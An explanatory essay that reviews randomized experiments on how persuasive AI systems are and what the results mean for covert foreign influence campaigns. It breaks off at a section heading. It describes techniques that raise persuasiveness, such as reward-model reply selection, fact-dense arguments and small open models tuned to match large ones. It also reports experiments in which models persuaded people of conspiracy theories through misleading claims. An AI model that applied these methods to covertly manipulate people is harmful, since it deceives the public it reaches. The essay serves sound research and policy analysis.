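# What experiments on AI persuasion imply for foreign influence operations

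## What a covert campaign must achieve and what an experiment measures

A foreign influence operation is an organized attempt by a state, or by people working for one, to shift opinion or politics in another country while hiding who they are or what they want. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and describes a typical case. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to promote an "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts based in Israel, whose index of national sovereignty presented Russia favorably. Because the definition requires concealment, it excludes a foreign ministry that argues for its policy under its own name.

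Operators of this kind now have large language models (LLMs), AI systems that can write messages and hold conversations. Since 2023 researchers have run large randomized experiments on how much LLM-written text changes people's views, and people often cite the results as evidence that states can now run far more effective covert campaigns. Whether that follows depends on what the campaigns are for and what the experiments measure.

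Campaigns have several aims. Some try to change what people think. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian operation that set up a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Others try to deepen existing divisions. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, describes Spamouflage, a Chinese network that posed as American voters to spread divisive material around the 2022 and 2024 elections. Campaigns can also try to make a view look more popular than it is (astroturfing) or frighten critics into silence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese effort to silence critics, apparently with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its tactics included filing bogus complaints against dissidents'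 accounts and impersonating US officials.

The aims overlap in practice. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes a cluster of accounts, likely run from China, that produced comments claiming that data centers were raising household electricity prices. An operator could have posted the same comments to convince readers, to intensify the dispute or to make opposition look bigger.

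Persuasion experiments measure only the first of these aims, a change in what people think. A campaign can frighten a dissident into no longer posting without changing her mind. Astroturfing can succeed with a journalist or politician through the number of comments, even if none of them is persuasive. The usual measure, the average shift in opinion, can also miss division. If half of a group moves up ten points and the other half moves down ten, the average shift is zero.

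### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a design typical of the field. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, at about £12 an hour. Each participant first rated a position on a British policy question, using three 0-to-100 items. Software then randomly assigned them a partner for a text conversation: an AI system told to argue for the position, a human persuader with the same task, or, for the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or a machine. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the position again.

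The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' averages at the end. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, and the people who talked with the persuader finish at 53 and the control group at 42. The effect is 11 points, not 13, because people's answers drift a little when they answer the same question twice. The researchers can credit the 11 points to the conversation because they assigned people to the groups at random.

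Other teams vary parts of this design. Many test a static message, a single text that the reader cannot answer, such as a post or an article. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher who argued for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The control group watched an unrelated video. The researchers asked the questions again five weeks later, and 3,412 of the original 5,198 participants answered.

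AI companies have sometimes tested persuasion by asking raters how persuasive a text seems to them. Chen and colleagues object that such ratings rarely track how much a text actually changes people's views. The before-and-after design with a control group provides much stronger evidence.

### What a shift of ten points means

An average shift of 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100 does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. An example with ten invented people, in which anyone above 50 counts as a supporter, shows the difference.

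| Ten people | Before | After | Average shift | People who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm opponents who soften | all at 20 | all at 30 | 10 points | 0 |
| A single convert | nine at 20, one at 0 | nine at 20, one at 100 | 10 points | 1 |
| Waverers who tip over | all at 45 | all at 55 | 10 points | 10 |

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) gives an everyday example of the top row. A man who is mildly against beer talks to the barman and ends up lukewarm about it, but would still rather have white wine.

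The two quantities are easy to confuse because researchers report both in "percentage points". Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI moved attitudes by about 14 percentage points in their first two studies, meaning 14 points on the attitude scale. Chen and colleagues report that support for the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points, meaning 13 more supporters in every hundred people. These figures can't be compared, and a reader can't calculate one quantity from the other. Among the volunteers in the British study who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, a much larger figure than 14. That 48% includes opponents who might have changed their minds anyway.

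A ten-point shift in opinion helps a campaign most where many voters are close to changing their vote, because an election counts votes rather than strength of support.

### The chain a campaign must complete

A volunteer in an experiment has agreed to listen. A foreign operator has to start further back, and the whole task is a product of four terms:

**people targeted × share who see and engage × average shift × share of the shift that lasts**

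The two middle terms come from political science. John Zaller argued in 1992 that people must *receive* a political message before they can *accept* it. Reception here means that the intended audience sees the message and gives it some attention. Chen and colleagues built their study around the point that most research on AI persuasion covers only acceptance.

A hypothetical campaign shows how the product behaves. If an operator targets a million people, 1% of them engage, their views shift by an average of 10 points, and a fifth of that shift lasts, the result is a lasting shift of two points among 10,000 people, or 0.02 points averaged over the million. A better model that doubles the shift raises that average to 0.04, while raising engagement to 10% instead brings it to 0.2. Doubling any one term doubles the result, but some terms can vary more than others. Engagement can vary a hundredfold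 between a post that few people open and one that spreads, whereas a 10-point shift can grow at most tenfold on a 100-point scale.

Both the 1% and the one-fifth are plausible. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 of them wrote at least two messages. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their volunteers again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Much of the loss can come early. In the American study, the chatbot's effect had shrunk by more than two-fifths after five weeks. How much this matters to a campaign depends on its timing, because a message that reaches voters the day before they vote hardly needs to last.

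Most experiments fix the first two terms by design. Researchers choose the participants and pay them, which secures their attention, and the British team also excluded volunteers who failed an engagement check. This is the right way to measure acceptance, because including people who never read the message would dilute the effect toward zero. But these experiments measure only the third term and sometimes the fourth. The third term may also change outside the laboratory, because the people a covert account draws into conversation may not resemble those who sign up for surveys.

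### Three views of what AI changes

Those who write about AI and influence operations mostly accept that chatbots can persuade. They disagree about which part of the chain AI improves.

What might be called the persuasion view is that AI's power to change minds itself alters what a campaign can do. Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that LLMs will sway people by producing masses of factual-sounding claims, with little need for psychological insight into the reader. An operator can give a model a persona, say a middle-aged woman with settled politics, and have it talk to voters around the clock in any language, keeping the same character across platforms and elections. The operator would probably choose an open-weight model, which anybody can download, because a company that hosts a model can detect the campaign and cut it off. Olejnik expects AI to decide some close contests. The argument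 rests partly on low cost and high volume, but mainly on the claim that each conversation shifts the voter's views.

Hackenburg and colleagues belong only partly to this camp, and their warning is more conditional. If AI argues better than professionals do, states and others with the money and the best systems could replace human persuaders with it. A shortage of human workers has so far limited disinformation and campaigns to pressure individuals, and AI would relieve that shortage. But the researchers also note that platforms can keep accounts out and that 15 minutes of someone's attention is hard to get without paying for it.

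The attention view rests entirely on that last reservation. Simon, a researcher at Oxford, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* adds that people discount messages from sources they distrust and will probably learn to treat chatbots the same way. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticizes the experiments themselves. Their subjects engage by definition and trust the AI by default, and their willingness to take part suggests that they do not hold their beliefs very strongly. A doorstep canvasser has none of these advantages. On this view, a more persuasive model doesn't remove the main obstacle to influencing people, because persuasiveness was never that obstacle.

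In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) defines persuasion broadly to include capturing attention and building relationships as well as winning arguments. On this definition, Linch places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at his or her own job. The estimate is a judgment, not a calculation, and gives real-world impressions more weight than experiments. It depends heavily on the broad definition, under which a system that is superb at winning debates but cannot get a hearing is only mediocre at persuasion.

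The production view is common among people who track campaigns for a living. They think AI helps operators by cutting costs, increasing volume and improving language skill, and they expect little from the individual message. Hanhijärvi describes AI as a force multiplier for the existing tactics of Chinese and Russian networks, which can now translate, adapt and mass-produce content more cheaply, but considers the impact of the new tools limited for now. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, argue that AI has made these operations less polished, because operators can now choose quantity over credibility at almost no expense. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, argues that AI can raise quality as well as quantity, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

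People who hold the production view disagree about whether AI helps with delivery. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, who sees an ability to "develop and deliver" at unprecedented speed and scale. Michigan Public (2024) reported OpenAI's Ben Nimmo as saying that AI brings volume and better translation but doesn't solve distribution, the problem of getting content in front of people in a way that seems credible. If Nakasone is right, cheap production lets a campaign reach more people, but if Nimmo is right, much of the text goes unread and the production view becomes similar to the attention view.

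Experiments can settle some of this. They can test whether a message tailored to its reader persuades better than a generic one, which would give an advantage to states that hold personal data on foreigners. They can also test whether larger models and live conversation add much persuasive effect. This matters because the persuasion view relies on long exchanges with capable systems, while many covert accounts only leave posts and comments. The production view could still be right if the answer to both questions is no. The hardest question for the persuasion view is whether the effects hold outside the experiment, among people who aren't paid to listen.

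## Does tailoring a message to the person make it more persuasive?

The worry about personalized propaganda is older than LLMs. In the 2016 US presidential race, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data on 50 million voters to help choose who saw which ads, and its chief executive claimed it could exploit voters' psychological weaknesses. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, judge that the firm most likely exaggerated. But in 2016 people had to write each version of a message, and an LLM can now write one for every voter at almost no cost.

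Tailoring can only work if people differ in what persuades them. If the same argument for sanctions on China works best for nearly everyone, a version written for retired Republican women won't be more persuasive. Political scientists have mostly found that a given message changes different groups' views by similar amounts, although some experiments have found a benefit from microtargeting on particular issues.

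Researchers have tested messages tailored to the reader's personality or to their demographics and politics, and conversations that respond to the reasons people give for their views. Most of the tests on personality and demographics used GPT-3, ChatGPT 3.5 or GPT-4, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

### Personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small experiments with 1,788 people in all. The researchers had GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5 write ads for iPhones, sneakers and a weekend in Rome, along with political appeals for climate action. Most of the ads targeted one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion or openness to experience. In the first experiment, each participant saw an iPhone ad for outgoing people next to one for reserved people and marked which was more effective.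 Extraverts tended to favor the ad for outgoing people. Openness showed the same pattern, but agreeableness made no difference. Across all the experiments, 30 of the 33 such effects tested went in the expected direction, and 20 were statistically significant.

Participants in these experiments rated the messages, and in the later experiments they also said how much they would pay for the product or donate to the politician. None of the experiments measured whether the messages changed anyone's beliefs. When 320 people each saw only one version of a message, they rated it higher if it matched them but did not offer significantly more money.

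Most of the experiments also couldn't show whether matching messages did better because the match helped or because the mismatch hurt. Only the last one, with 297 people, compared personalized ads with generic ones. The personalized Rome ad scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, and people who saw it first were willing to pay $117 more for the trip. Personalizing the sneaker ad brought no significant gain.

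Simchon and colleagues tested political ads in four experiments in Britain, one with 440 people and the others with about 800 each. Every participant rated the persuasiveness of ten ads on a five-point scale and then answered questions that measured openness. Two experiments used real Facebook ads, and the other two used versions that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people high or low in openness. People gave higher ratings to ads that suited their level of openness, but the differences were small. The effect was less than half as large for ChatGPT's versions as for the real ads, and the effect for GPT-3's versions narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.057).

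From these ratings, Simchon and colleagues estimate that a better match would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 who see an ad. They count a person as persuaded once that person's rating of the ad passes the middle of the scale, but this can happen without any change in the person's view of the party behind the ad. To defend this measure, they cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, which leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained.

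The preference for matching ads seems hard to change. In one of Matz's experiments, it persisted after participants learned that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found much the same with pop-up warnings on political ads. So personality tailoring reliably makes people like a message somewhat more, but these experiments weren't designed to test whether it changes their politics.

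### Demographics and politics

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured attitudes directly, with 8,587 participants. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues. Some people got a generic message, and others got one tailored to between one and nine of their attributes, such as age, education and party. Another group got messages tailored to the wrong attributes, as might happen if the sender's database confused them with someone else. The figures below are persuasive effects in percentage points, compared with a control group.

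| Issue | Generic message | Fitted to the reader | Fitted to wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the generic message did 1.37 points better than the tailored one, but the difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.226). If the two were equally persuasive, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 23 of every 100 such experiments. These figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of tailoring that runs roughly from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.8, so a large benefit is unlikely here. Messages tailored to nine of a person's attributes worked no better than messages tailored to one.

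In the NATO row, the correctly tailored message beat the wrongly tailored one by almost five points, but the generic message beat both. An experiment that compared only matching and mismatched messages, as most of Matz's did, would have made tailoring look effective.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations for their result. The strongest argument for a policy may depend on the policy and not on the reader. GPT-4 may also misjudge what a group believes, or reduce the group to a stereotype that its members find off-putting. A better model could fix the last two problems but not the first. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), which responds to two of the researchers behind the personality experiments, Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result does not rule out effective personalization by AI, and they expect later studies to find some advantage.

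A second study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. It reports two experiments from May 2024 with a total of 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and the other on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in a generic message, a message based on the participant's demographic and political answers, or a six-turn conversation. Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The experiments could detect a difference of about two points between messages, so they may have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring. A much larger experiment on AI conversation, which Hackenburg and another team published in *Science* in 2025, included newer models and found only a small gain from personalization.

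The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their experiment, 900 Americans took part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topics were split into three groups by how strongly people tend to feel about them, which made 12 conditions with 50 debates each. Participants argued a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

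In this study, people who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than people who debated a human without that data. This widely circulated figure is easy to misread because it describes a change in odds, not in probability. If 30% of the people who debated a human ended above some level of agreement, the odds would be 30 to 70, and raising them by 81.2% would bring the share to about 44%, not 54%.

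The other figure, 64.4%, is the same result in a different form (odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to 1.812 ÷ 2.812). It applies to pairs in which one person debated GPT-4 with data, the other debated a human, and one of them ended up closer to their opponent's side. In 64.4% of those pairs, that was the person who debated GPT-4. The figure excludes ties, which are common on a five-point scale, so it is not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or about 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Some of that advantage reflects a weak baseline, because debates in every other condition tended to make people more committed to the side they had been told to argue.

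Both figures use a human baseline, so isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with data to GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues report that this difference was barely significant (P = 0.04), and their estimates imply that the data raised GPT-4's odds by about half. The estimates are imprecise because each type of opponent had only 150 debates. GPT-4 without data could have had anything from 16% lower odds than a human to 77% higher. Human opponents got no significant benefit from the same data, though they had only minutes to use it. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), has slightly different numbers (81.7% and 820 participants) because the team was still collecting debates.

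Data may have helped GPT-4 in these debates and not in the other experiments because a debate gives a model several chances to pick an issue that the other person cares about, while a static message gives it one. Salvi and colleagues suspect something similar, since they found no difference in writing style between GPT-4's debates with and without data. But GPT-4 also had participants' background information in the persuasive conversations that Argyle and colleagues ran, and those conversations did no better than a single generic message. Argyle's team did not test the same conversation without the data, so their result doesn't rule out the explanation. Chance is at least as plausible, because the debate result was so close to the threshold for statistical significance. The larger experiments deserve more weight, and they suggest that demographic data adds a point or two at most to a political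 message.

### A person's own reasons

Age and party are only indirect clues to what a person thinks. A chatbot can simply ask.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence in a conversation, while a control group talked with the AI about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% in relative terms, so a person who started at 80 on the 0-to-100 scale would typically end near 64. The effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

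*Science*, which published the paper, has since flagged it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, down from 2,190, and still show a fall in belief of roughly 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Members of the original team have also reported falls in belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic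 Conspiracy Theories*) and in theories about unfolding events (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*).

The finding is solid, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from tailoring. The control group talked about an unrelated topic, so the 20% combines the effects of the facts, the back-and-forth and the fit to the person's own reasons. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied key features of the conversations across eight groups, and the effect remained after most of the changes. Evidence from several teams indicates that AI persuades in conversation mainly by supplying a lot of relevant facts. Hearing someone's reasons may help mainly because the model can then tell which facts are relevant.

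AI conversations appear to change people's beliefs even under a false identity, which matters for covert operations. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought the AI was human. Until recently, it was unclear whether a conversation could spread a false belief as effectively as it removes one, because a model that argues against a conspiracy theory has the evidence on its side.

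*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. The experiments had no control group, because earlier studies of this type had found almost no change in belief among people who talked about something else. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100.

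| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the AI was not consistently more persuasive when it argued for the truth, although very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against a theory. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

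Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds and barely reduced its ability to debunk. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other conversations, it often misled people by picking true but suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A fact-checker would have trouble with a campaign that worked this way, because each claim would be true. The instruction also wouldn't protect people from a hostile operator, who doesn't want the model to be accurate.

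Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, the people who had heard the case for a theory had a second conversation, in which an AI told them they had been misled and rebutted the false claims from the first. Their belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. But these people heard the correction at once, from the researchers who had arranged the deception. The targets of a covert campaign would have to come across a correction on their own, perhaps weeks later and from a source they don't trust.

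The results on sharing are more encouraging. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for one, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. This is a serious limitation for an operator who hopes converts will spread the message for free.

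### What personal data is worth to a foreign operator

On this evidence, a state that feeds stolen or purchased profiles into an LLM should expect its messages to be little more persuasive than a good generic text. If the profiles are wrong, the messages may even be less persuasive. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, messages tailored to the wrong attributes had half the effect of generic ones, and profiles that are years old or belong to someone else would lead to the same error.

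The usual fields in a database are also poor predictors of who is easy to persuade. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments, they found no reliable link between people's age, race, religiosity or politics and how much their views changed. Education and gender made a modest difference. Trust in AI mattered more, but an operator posing as a human can hardly use that.

Besides tailoring messages, personal data can help a campaign choose whom to contact, such as voters in a close district or speakers of a particular language. None of these experiments tested that use. Personal data can also help an operator impersonate or threaten someone.

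An operator might learn from a voter file that a woman is 52 and a registered Democrat, but not why she supports sending weapons to Ukraine. Her public posts may reveal some of her reasons, and a covert account can reply to those. The operator has to draw her into a conversation to learn the rest and answer them as the chatbots did in these experiments.

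## Do larger models and live conversation make AI more persuasive?

An operator who can't draw people into a conversation can still publish articles and posts. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared AI-written articles with real propaganda. They took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating its main point, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new versions.

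In December 2021, 8,221 American adults took a survey. Each person gave an opinion on four of the six topics without reading anything, which supplied the control data, and then read articles on the other two. Without an article, 24.4% agreed with the main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US-Mexico border wall. Agreement was 47.4% among people who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version.

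A little human help closed the gap between GPT-3's articles and the originals. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles didn't make their intended point, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, which is not significantly different from the figure for the originals. With better-written prompts and only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That figure overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because the researchers chose the best articles using survey results that a propagandist wouldn't have.

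The increase of 19 percentage points is in the share of people who agreed with a factual claim, often an obscure one, just after reading an article that asserted it. Someone can accept that Saudi Arabia offered money for a wall without changing her opinion of Saudi Arabia. The comparison between the two kinds of article is more useful. With very little human work, an early LLM wrote propaganda about as persuasive as real propaganda, so it made propaganda easier to produce but not clearly more persuasive.

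### Larger models and short texts

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much more persuasive larger models are. They had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US issues, such as assisted suicide and foreign aid. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. They gave the 22 open models identical further training so that differences in tuning wouldn't distort the comparison. The 25,982 American participants read a message from a model or a human, or no message.

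A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 points. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of model size, so a model with ten times as many parameters was about 2.9 points more persuasive. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds about 2.9 points, but adding another 2.9 takes 700 billion parameters.

Even this may overstate the effect of model size. A curve that levels off fit the data somewhat better, and it implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than a point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. The data don't rule out a steeper curve, under which future models could gain as much as 5 points. But GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the messages written by humans.

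The researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Models that averaged two out of three or less persuaded nobody, and the largest models had perfect scores. Once the researchers adjusted for these scores, size no longer made a significant difference. Small models apparently did worse because they failed these basic tests, and a model that reliably passes them seems to gain little from being bigger. However, the scores could stand in for some other quality that improves with size.

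Topic also matters. An earlier version of the study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), reports large shifts in opinion on veterans' healthcare and small ones on affirmative action. An operator who publishes short texts may therefore gain more from choosing an issue where people are persuadable than from using a larger model.

### What conversation and training add

Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from conversation, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did in a far larger set of experiments, published in *Science* in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

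| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Training to pick persuasive replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Training to pick persuasive replies (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
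| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The researchers report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than static text for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5, although a gain of 2.9 points on a base of 6.1 is nearly 48%. Either way, static text had about two-thirds of the effect of conversation.

Post-training, the further training that shapes a base model's behavior, mattered more than size. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between them. The researchers project a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

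The researchers also did their own post-training. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and used the one the reward model scored highest. This kind of post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

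The study's preprint, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), reports that the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* quotes Hackenburg as saying that "very small, widely-available models" can match massive proprietary ones. This matters for states whose operators can't use commercial models.

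But the small model relied on a large one, because its reward model was a version of GPT-4o. An operator could use an open model instead, but would still need a large set of conversations, with each person's opinion measured before and after. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence is easier and free, and it raised the model's effect by 27%, from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

Personalization added less than half a point, even though some models received people's written explanations of their views as well as personal details. People could still give their reasons to the other models during the conversation, so responding to those reasons may still make a model more persuasive.

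### AI against skilled persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It moved opinions 5.9 points further than the 19 canvassers, who had typically already held about 10,000 conversations.

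The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards but improved by only one point, which could be chance, and remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the estimated difference in persuasion between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

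Even the tie is valuable to an operator, who can run many copies of software that argues in text as well as coached champion debaters. But the comparison may exaggerate AI's advantage over a real influence operation's staff. The experiment blocked copying and pasting, so the human persuaders couldn't use prepared answers as paid commenters could.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with campaign advertising. Their two experiments tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 participants. In the first, chatbots raised the share of participants who supported in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Chatbots that argued against a higher minimum wage also had a larger effect than an ad, 13.6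 points compared with 5.9. But the ad's figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier experiment, because a technical fault left the new video blank.

Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. The same group's earlier study had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, and the researchers attribute the change to newer models. The tuition video achieved two-thirds of the conversation's effect with much less effort from the viewer, who only had to watch for a minute at most. The typical conversation ran to seven turns, with more than 600 words from the chatbot.

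### How much depends on facts

The British experiments suggest that AI is more persuasive when it makes more fact-checkable claims in a conversation, a measure called claim density. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight instructions, and the one to use facts and evidence worked best. Appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

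The comparison with debaters fits this pattern. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and the limits on the AI changed the speed and length of its responses as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims.

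More claims also meant more errors. The share of accurate claims by the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. People were also bad at noticing them. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, whether people felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

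The American evidence complicates this account. Chen, Kalla and Le gave chatbots the same instruction to argue with facts and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, the instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive. The largest shifts came in conversations where the chatbot urged people to act, such as by calling a state representative, but a chatbot may mostly do that once someone already agrees.

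Claim density remains the best general explanation for AI's advantage in long conversations, because the *Science* experiments covered hundreds of issues and the American ones covered only two. But the American experiments used newer models, which may offer plenty of facts without being told to. Asking a current model for even more facts may therefore not make it more persuasive.

### Whether people stay persuaded and act

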